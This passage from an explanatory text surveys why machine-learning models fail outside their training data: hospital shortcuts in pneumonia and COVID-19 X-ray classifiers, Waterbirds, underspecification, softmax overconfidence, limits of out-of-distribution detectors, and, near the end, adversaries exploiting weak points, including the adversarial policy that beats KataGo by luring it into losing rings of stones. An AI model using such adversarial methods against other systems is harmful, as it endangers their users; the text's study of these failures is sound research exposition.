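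The 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the data. Among Mount Sinai's X-rays alone the AUC was 0.805, and among NIH's it was 0.733. The pooled figure can exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of all the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Now pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of such pairs, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and in about 25% both come from the same place. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one wins the first kind of pair and ties on the second, so its AUC is about

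$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861. Their networks could easily have learned it, since another network they trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

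The hospital is a genuine clue to a patient's risk, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of her own patients have pneumonia, so it is fair to call the model's reliance on it an error. For her purpose, the relevant figure is 0.805.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

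| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test data from those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at the training hospitals, but in Indiana every version trained on unequal rates did worse than the balanced one. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for 0.641 overlaps the one for 0.732. The rise in scores at the training hospitals is far too large to be due to chance.

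Pooling also had an advantage. In Indiana, the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data with their natural disease rates scored 0.815, higher than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). Those estimates are imprecise too, but they suggest that the shortcut did harm mainly because anyone who read only the 0.931 would have expected far too much of the network.

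A model trained on data from only one hospital could still learn to use where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

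### COVID-19 detectors

Many COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 had a more extreme form of this flaw in their training data. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers often took every positive image from one source and every negative image from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from websites and figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. The detector did very well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a similar result for CT scans,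 where one model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

A drop like that can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Patients whose X-rays appear in publications probably have unusually visible disease, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify by comparison. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

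The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the output often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped these letters between two images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the letters could decide the outcome, though a single pair of images cannot show how often they did.

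The problem remained even when the positive and negative images came from the same region. A detector trained on the Valencia X-rays also did well on images from that collection and badly on the other collection. The positive images came from several hospitals in the region and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two sets were from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that happens to work there too. For example, the patient's position in the picture differed between sick and healthy patients in both of their collections. They infer that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, but nobody has measured each contribution separately.

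The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

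### Waterbirds

Hospitals differ in too many ways for anyone to list every possible shortcut in an X-ray. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built a dataset with a single known shortcut, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

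A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, with each of the four combinations of bird and background weighted by its share of the training images. In the worst combination, its accuracy was 60.0%. Errors in a combination as rare as waterbirds on land (1.2% of the training images) barely lower the average, as with the obstacle detector's errors at night.

The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions that showed waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised those images without learning to recognise other waterbirds on land.

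The same researchers found the pattern in data that nobody had pasted together. A network that judged whether celebrities had blond hair was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time for blond men, who were rare in the data. A language model learned to judge whether one sentence contradicts another from examples in which words like "never" usually appeared with a contradiction. It was right 82.5% of the time on average and 65.7% of the time in its worst group.

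### When several rules tie on the held-out test

In the cows and camels example, the background was the better cue in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures structural, because the rule with the best held-out score has to use the shortcut. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the picture, so a rule that ignored the ink would have scored lower. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and a model that learns to look for the drain may miss patients who still need one.

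But often several rules do equally well, and the held-out test cannot choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes the disease on at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate

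$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

A forecaster can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. Growth of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$ equally well. The number of people infected at once peaks at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 48% in the second. With only the early data, the forecaster has no grounds for choosing between them, and the result depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

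Neural networks have millions of parameters, which allow many more ties between models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

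They found the same thing in a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions performed almost identically on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a fifth type that was missing from it. That test had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

Random choices can also determine which shortcut a model uses. Researchers trained versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well, but some linked occupations much more closely than others to the sex of the people who usually hold them. Simple linear models also have this weakness. In a test of 1,000 linear formulas that predicted eye pressure from genes, performance on British people was only weakly related to performance on other people (a rank correlation of 0.135).

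In all these cases, the training data do not determine which rule the model will learn. If a hospital tests one model and then installs a retrained copy with the same held-out score, the copy may behave quite differently on the hospital's own patients.

### Is the fault in the data or in the learner?

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, mostly blames the data. He told Communications of the ACM that "in some ways models are just a mirror of the data". For instance, images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, so models learn to associate the traces these scanners leave in the images with the disease. On this view, a better learning method will not help much, because any good method will find the same patterns.

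The strongest evidence for this is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only the pneumonia rates and kept the network and training method the same. The performance gap between the home hospitals and Indiana appeared or disappeared depending on those rates. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap in much simpler models, which also supports Madry's view.

Datasets contain plenty of shortcuts. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network was given only a small, seemingly blank corner of each picture. On a collection of faces, it identified the right person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On images from inside the digestive tract, its accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The corners therefore contain clues to the answer, although a network given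 the whole picture might not rely on them.

A model can learn the wrong feature even when the data contain another that works just as well, and the cause can lie in the learner. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners, so shape and position both predicted the answer perfectly. The network learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. They note that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut from the same images, because its design makes position hard to use.

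Networks tend to learn easy rules first, which researchers call simplicity bias. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that when an easy feature is enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn it instead of the features that make up the object. The usual loss function is part of the explanation, because once a network classifies most images correctly with high confidence, the average loss is small and there is little pressure to learn more. Gradient descent also seems to favour simple functions. What counts as simple depends on the network and may not match what people find simple. For example, standard image networks rely so much on surface texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

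After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, a standard network was right 93.8% of the time on average but only 6.7% of the time in its worst group. After 300 passes, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. These results are consistent with the network learning the background first and the birds later. But fewer than a quarter of the training images showed waterbirds, so an early tendency to answer "landbird" may partly explain the low initial accuracy in the worst group.

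Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty on large parameters. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was still 96.6%. The photographs were the same, so the standard method had failed to use information they contained. Madry's side could fairly reply that the new method needed someone to record the background of every training image, which gave it extra data of a sort.

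The two sides are mostly describing different cases. If the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does, a learner that maximises accuracy will use it, and the remedy has to come from different data or a different objective. The early COVID-19 collections are the extreme case. When every positive image comes from one source, a learner cannot determine from the images and labels whether "positive" means the disease or the source, just as it cannot learn how to treat snow from data without snow. In the stars and moons example, and to a large extent in Waterbirds, the intended feature would have predicted the labels at least as well, and the learner's own bias led it to the shortcut. The medical cases seem closer to the first kind, although the variation between identically trained eye-disease models suggests that the learner also plays a part.

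### Has scale helped?

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that adding data rarely removes shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. They were sceptical that shortcuts would fade as datasets and models grew, even though larger datasets contain more cows on beaches and larger models can learn more features.

D'Amour and colleagues provide a partial test. Besides ResNet-50, they tested BiT, a larger network first trained on JFT-300M, which contains roughly 300 million images. BiT scored 55.5% on the heavily pixelated pictures and 46.2% on pictures with very low contrast, compared with 19.7% and 9.1% for ResNet-50. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the images, and two copies of BiT disagreed on 25%. These are large improvements, but copies of BiT that tied on the usual test still varied by chance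 under the new conditions, and on low contrast they varied more than copies of ResNet-50 did. Most of these tests also degrade the whole picture, so they bear only indirectly on whether a network has learned to recognize the animal or the grass.

Specialised methods had not solved even the Waterbirds problem by late 2025. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, most existing methods became notably less accurate on that group. This suggests some of their earlier success depended on the particular birds in the benchmark.

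An experiment on 4,795 pictures of birds is weak evidence about the large vision-language models of 2026, which learn from far more images. A model that has already trained on pictures of ducks in car parks should be less easily misled by a small skewed collection. There is less reason for optimism about medical images, because a bigger collection from the same hospitals has the same tokens, scanners and disease rates. Repeating the engineered pneumonia experiment on a current model, changing only the disease rate at each hospital, would measure how much scale has helped.

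## Inputs unlike the training data: brittleness and misplaced confidence

A network that has learned to tell cows from camels will also sort a photograph of a bus into one of those two classes. It computes a score for each class it trained on and none for "something else". The usual last step, called softmax, turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

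People usually read the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence. With two classes, it can never fall below 50%, whatever the picture shows. A user who saw a figure near 50% would at least know that something was odd about the bus. But the figure is often much higher, and in some models it rises as inputs get stranger.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference $d$ between the scores:

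$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a packing plant trains a linear model to tell lemons from grapefruit by their diameter, and the difference comes out as the diameter in centimetres minus 8. (The figures are invented.)

| Object | Diameter | Score difference | Confidence in "grapefruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grapefruit | 10 cm | 2 | 88% |
| Large grapefruit | 12 cm | 4 | 98% |
| Melon | 16 cm | 8 | 99.97% |

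The distance from the 8 cm boundary doubles with each row, and so does the score difference. The model is most confident about the melon, the only kind of object missing from its training data. The 99.97% is reasonable if the object must be either a lemon or a grapefruit, since a 16 cm lemon would be even odder than a 16 cm grapefruit, but it is badly wrong as the probability that the object is a grapefruit.

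Neural networks aren't linear, but many of them are linear in pieces. Their units often use a function called ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that the melon problem is general:

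1. Take almost any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number, so that it moves outwards along a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good.
3. From there on the scores are linear, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.
4. Confidence in the class with the highest score therefore approaches 100%.

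The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes have scores with the same slope in that last region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, delays the rise in confidence but does not prevent it.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be moved outwards indefinitely, and the theorem does not strictly apply to photographs. Hein and his co-workers therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95% on new pictures of the same kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 74% on photographs of classrooms and 83% on random noise. Confidence fell on the unrelated images, but not by enough to identify them. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

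A radial basis function network behaves differently, because each score depends on how close the input is to the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that its confidence falls towards an even split between the classes as the input moves away from all of those examples. They also retrained the ordinary network with noise images added, penalising any confidence on these. Its average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26% with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but its confidence on classrooms stayed at about 74%.

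The problem also affects simple models with few inputs. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) describes a classifier that uses two distance sensors to detect whether a wall-following robot is turning sharply right. The training readings covered a small part of the possible combinations. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on those readings but only 66% accurate on test readings, and it remained very confident where it had no training examples. The weather models that forecast a plausible moderate storm instead of a Category 5 one were falsely reassuring in much the same way.

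### When is an input unlike the data?

An input can be unlike the training data because a single variable lies outside its training range or because the combination of values is new. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, made this distinction for ecologists who use climate records to predict where a species could live. They noted that most methods at the time checked each variable separately, and so missed new combinations of familiar values.

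Take a factory motor whose temperature and power consumption normally rise together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A motor that is two standard deviations hotter than average and uses two standard deviations more power is just working hard, and its distance is 2.1. A motor that is equally hot but uses two standard deviations less power than average has a distance of 8.9, and something may be blocking its cooling fan. Checking each variable's range separately would pass both motors.

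The distance can also miss inputs unlike the training data, because it treats the data as a single oval cloud. Gu and Easwaran trained a small network to reproduce a wavy curve from points between 0 and 5 and between 10 and 15, then tested it between 5 and 10. Its predictions there were very inaccurate, even though those inputs are within the overall range of the training data and near its average.

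With thousands of variables, both ideas run into trouble. If a collection has $n$ examples, the chance that a new value of one continuous variable is a record high or low is $2/(n+1)$. With 10,000 examples and 3,000 independent variables, the chance of at least one record is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{10{,}001}\right)^{3000} \approx 45\%$$

so the range criterion would flag nearly half of all perfectly ordinary inputs. For photographs it would flag almost nothing, because in a large collection nearly every pixel has been everything from black to white.

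A stricter definition of combinations uses the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Statisticians often call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and many people assume that models do well at the first and badly at the second. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this can't be right. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, they cite a theorem that a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly

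$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 100$ this is about 11 trillion. The theorem is about the limit of very large $d$, so the figure only indicates the scale, but real images follow the same pattern. The researchers checked whether ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of a million training images, using the internal features that a trained network computes from the pictures. The share inside the hull was 90% with 10 of the 512 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

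So practically every new photograph counts as extrapolation, including the many that networks classify correctly. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that an image's distance from the training hull may matter more than whether it falls outside. It reports that CIFAR-10's test images lie outside the hull by about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that this limits how far the model's boundaries between classes can go wrong.

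*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) proposes defining extrapolation instead as prediction where training examples are sparse. This handles the gap in the wavy curve, but in high dimensions examples are sparse everywhere, and any estimate of density depends on the features used to measure distance. No purely geometric definition seems to work for images.

Researchers who test models usually avoid the problem by defining the change by its origin, such as a different hospital or camera. Groh (2022) defends this approach in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, arguing that a shift between two distributions is a symptom of some change in how people created, collected or selected the data. The drawback is that a new hospital may be almost the same as the old one, or different in ways that nobody recorded.

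### What natural changes cost

The mildest test of this kind repeats the original data collection as closely as possible, as the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues did in 2019 when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Groh reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% across 67 ImageNet models and 34 CIFAR-10 models. On the new ImageNet set, ImageNetV2, accuracy usually fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

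Much of that loss may come from how the team chose the pictures. To match the old test set's difficulty, they asked a few people per picture whether it fitted its label and measured how often they agreed that it did. With so few people, some poor pictures score well by luck, and the fresh pool had more poor pictures. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), estimated that correcting for this shrinks the drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than people often think.

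For the ObjectNet test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's own test. That figure overstated the loss, because many of the photographs showed several objects and the model might name the wrong one. Ali Borji found in 2020 that cropping each picture to the intended object recovered roughly 10 to 15 points. The remaining loss is still large, and a model is called brittle when its accuracy drops this much after changes that would hardly slow a person down.

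WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one dataset, a model looks for tumours in images of tissue. It was right 93.2% of the time on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% of the time on images from a new hospital. In another, a model identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Its score (out of 100, averaged over species) dropped from 47 to 31 at new locations.

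Models that do better on the old test usually also do better on the new one. Recht's team found that each point gained on the original ImageNet test came with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2. This counts against the common suspicion that years of competition on one test set had produced models suited only to that set, because their gains would then have disappeared on new pictures. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found similarly close relationships for satellite images, the animal cameras and several other tasks.

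The rule is useful for choosing between models, but it has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for the tumour images and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. Another exception is the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which tied on ImageNet but scored differently on pixelated pictures. The pneumonia networks showed the reverse of the rule, probably because of shortcuts. Those with the best scores at their home hospitals tended to do worse in Indiana.

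The gap can remain even when the relation is close. Larger and more varied training data have narrowed it far more than better ImageNet scores have. The clearest early case was CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP matched pictures to class names without using ImageNet's training examples. The table compares it with a standard network that was trained on those examples and had the same accuracy on the ordinary test.

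| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Sketches of ImageNet's classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its size and training method as well as its data. Alex Fang and colleagues varied these factors separately in 2022 and concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause of its robustness. The web contains plenty of sketches and cluttered kitchens, so CLIP may not have had to extrapolate to them, much as GraphCast could forecast Dubai's flood from storms elsewhere. This matters to users only if their own cameras will record things that are missing from the web.

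### Easy questions in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the world finals in university programming and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers now look for brittleness in such systems using tasks that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

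The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve at least one variant in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some other models did far worse, and the widest gap between a model's best-case and consistent scores was 80 percentage points.

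Compounding errors explain part of the fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. The 86% therefore does not show that the best models are especially weak on variants. Small error rates matter more when a task needs many correct answers in succession. At 97% per step, a task with 20 independent steps would succeed a little over half the time.

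Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 short-answer visual questions that people find easy, after checks to remove ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

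Such checks matter when scores are this high. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that popular tests of language models contain enough wrong labels to hide real failures. If 3% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and it is natural to dismiss an imperfect model's remaining errors as faults in the test.

The 2026 scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions overall, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results also can't establish that gaps in the training data caused the errors, because outsiders cannot search these models' training data as climate scientists can search ERA5. Mugs and neon signs are surely common in the data, but mugs sorted by steam are probably rare, which would make them new combinations of familiar parts.

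### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model can't handle every input, unfamiliar ones might still be passed to a person or a simpler backup system. This requires a novelty detector (researchers usually say "out-of-distribution detector"), which scores each input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Most novelty detectors use a classifier already trained for another task. Some use the classifier's low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the input's features in the classifier's second-to-last layer are from those of the training examples, often by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

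Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in several settings no method that learns only from familiar inputs can be sure of coming close to the best possible detector of unfamiliar ones, though they add that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and an input that could belong to either group has no correct answer. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can be impossible even without overlap. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar.

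Extra assumptions can make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. But it can need an enormous number of examples. Five well-placed examples cover a line of length $10\tau$, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length takes billions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the data in those tests happen to be well separated.

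Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier trained for another task to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes and need not learn any others, so one trained to tell cats from trucks may not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

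Confidence fails for a different reason: it may be low for a familiar picture when two labels fit, such as one showing both a desk and a lamp, and high for a strange picture, like the melon. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Li and colleagues report even worse figures for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another: it accepted over 90% of examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples may have been correct.

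The same paper tests several popular repairs:

- Adding an "anything else" class works only for things that resemble its examples. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
- Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of foreign pictures improved detection on most tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the classes the network was supposed to know.
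- Larger models help slowly. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a classifier that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not separate them fully, and existing detectors did worse still.

A detector can also model the familiar inputs directly and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues explain why this can fail even when the model is perfect. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar readings follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags a reading of −3 because it is very improbable for a familiar input, even though it is about 3,000 times less probable for an unfamiliar one. A reading of 1.5 passes because it is fairly ordinary for a familiar input, but it is 2.7 times as probable for an unfamiliar one. The right decision depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and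 a designer who has only familiar data knows only one of them.

This argument seems correct, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, but useful detectors may still be possible for particular kinds, such as a dirty lens or a failed sensor, whose effects designers can produce in advance. Gu and Easwaran's robot is an example of another modest use. They divided the space of sensor readings into boxes, scored each box by how densely the training examples filled it, and proposed handing control to a backup when a reading fell in a sparse box. Models did make more errors in the sparse boxes on average. This method is easy to apply to two sensors but much harder to apply to a camera.

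Users may want to know whether an output is likely to be wrong, rather than whether the input is new. If an obstacle detector works well in fog, an alarm for every foggy image is a nuisance to the driver, even if the training data had no fog. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or report it, since training for one can make the other worse.

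Novelty detectors also raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with roughly the average error rates that Li and colleagues found will raise 40 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and miss the other 60. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss more unfamiliar inputs.

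## Weak points that an opponent can exploit

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a system can work for years without receiving the ones it handles worst, but an opponent can produce those inputs deliberately. Suppose the warehouse patrol robot has 100,000 encounters a year and overlooks people in one particular situation, which makes up a millionth of those encounters (the figures are invented). It will overlook somebody about once a decade. A thief who knows the situation and can bring it about will get past the robot on every visit.

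The rate of accidents depends on the expected loss $R_Q(f)$, in which each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency. An opponent can ignore those proportions. If $S$ is the set of inputs that he can bring about, the loss he can cause is

$$\max_{x \in S} L(y, f(x))$$

and the frequency of $x$ does not appear in it. Tests that limit the accident rate therefore say little about attacks. By the $3/n$ rule, a million encounters without a miss put the natural rate below about 3 in a million, but $S$ may still contain a situation in which the robot fails every time.

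An opponent can exploit a gap in the data only if they can find it and supply inputs that fall within it, though they can also create a new weakness by influencing the data. Nobody can create a Category 5 hurricane, for example, to exploit a weather model's errors on such storms. Other systems are easier to attack. Of the eleven kinds of attack in the catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues, seven involve no unauthorised access, because the attacker sends queries or contributes data as any other user would.

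### Go programs and rings of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which players call its liberties. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks at possible continuations. The more positions the search visits per move, the better KataGo plays.

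Most of the data problems described so far cannot arise with KataGo, because it can generate as many games as needed, the rules determine who won each one, and the game doesn't change from year to year.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network freely but had no access to its parameters, and it could make only legal moves. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

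So they trained another adversary against the patched program. This one entices KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beats KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

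The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 when he started with two extra stones, and said he could not be confident of doing so consistently. The two matches involved different versions of KataGo, but they give an idea of how much weaker it is on rings than on familiar positions.

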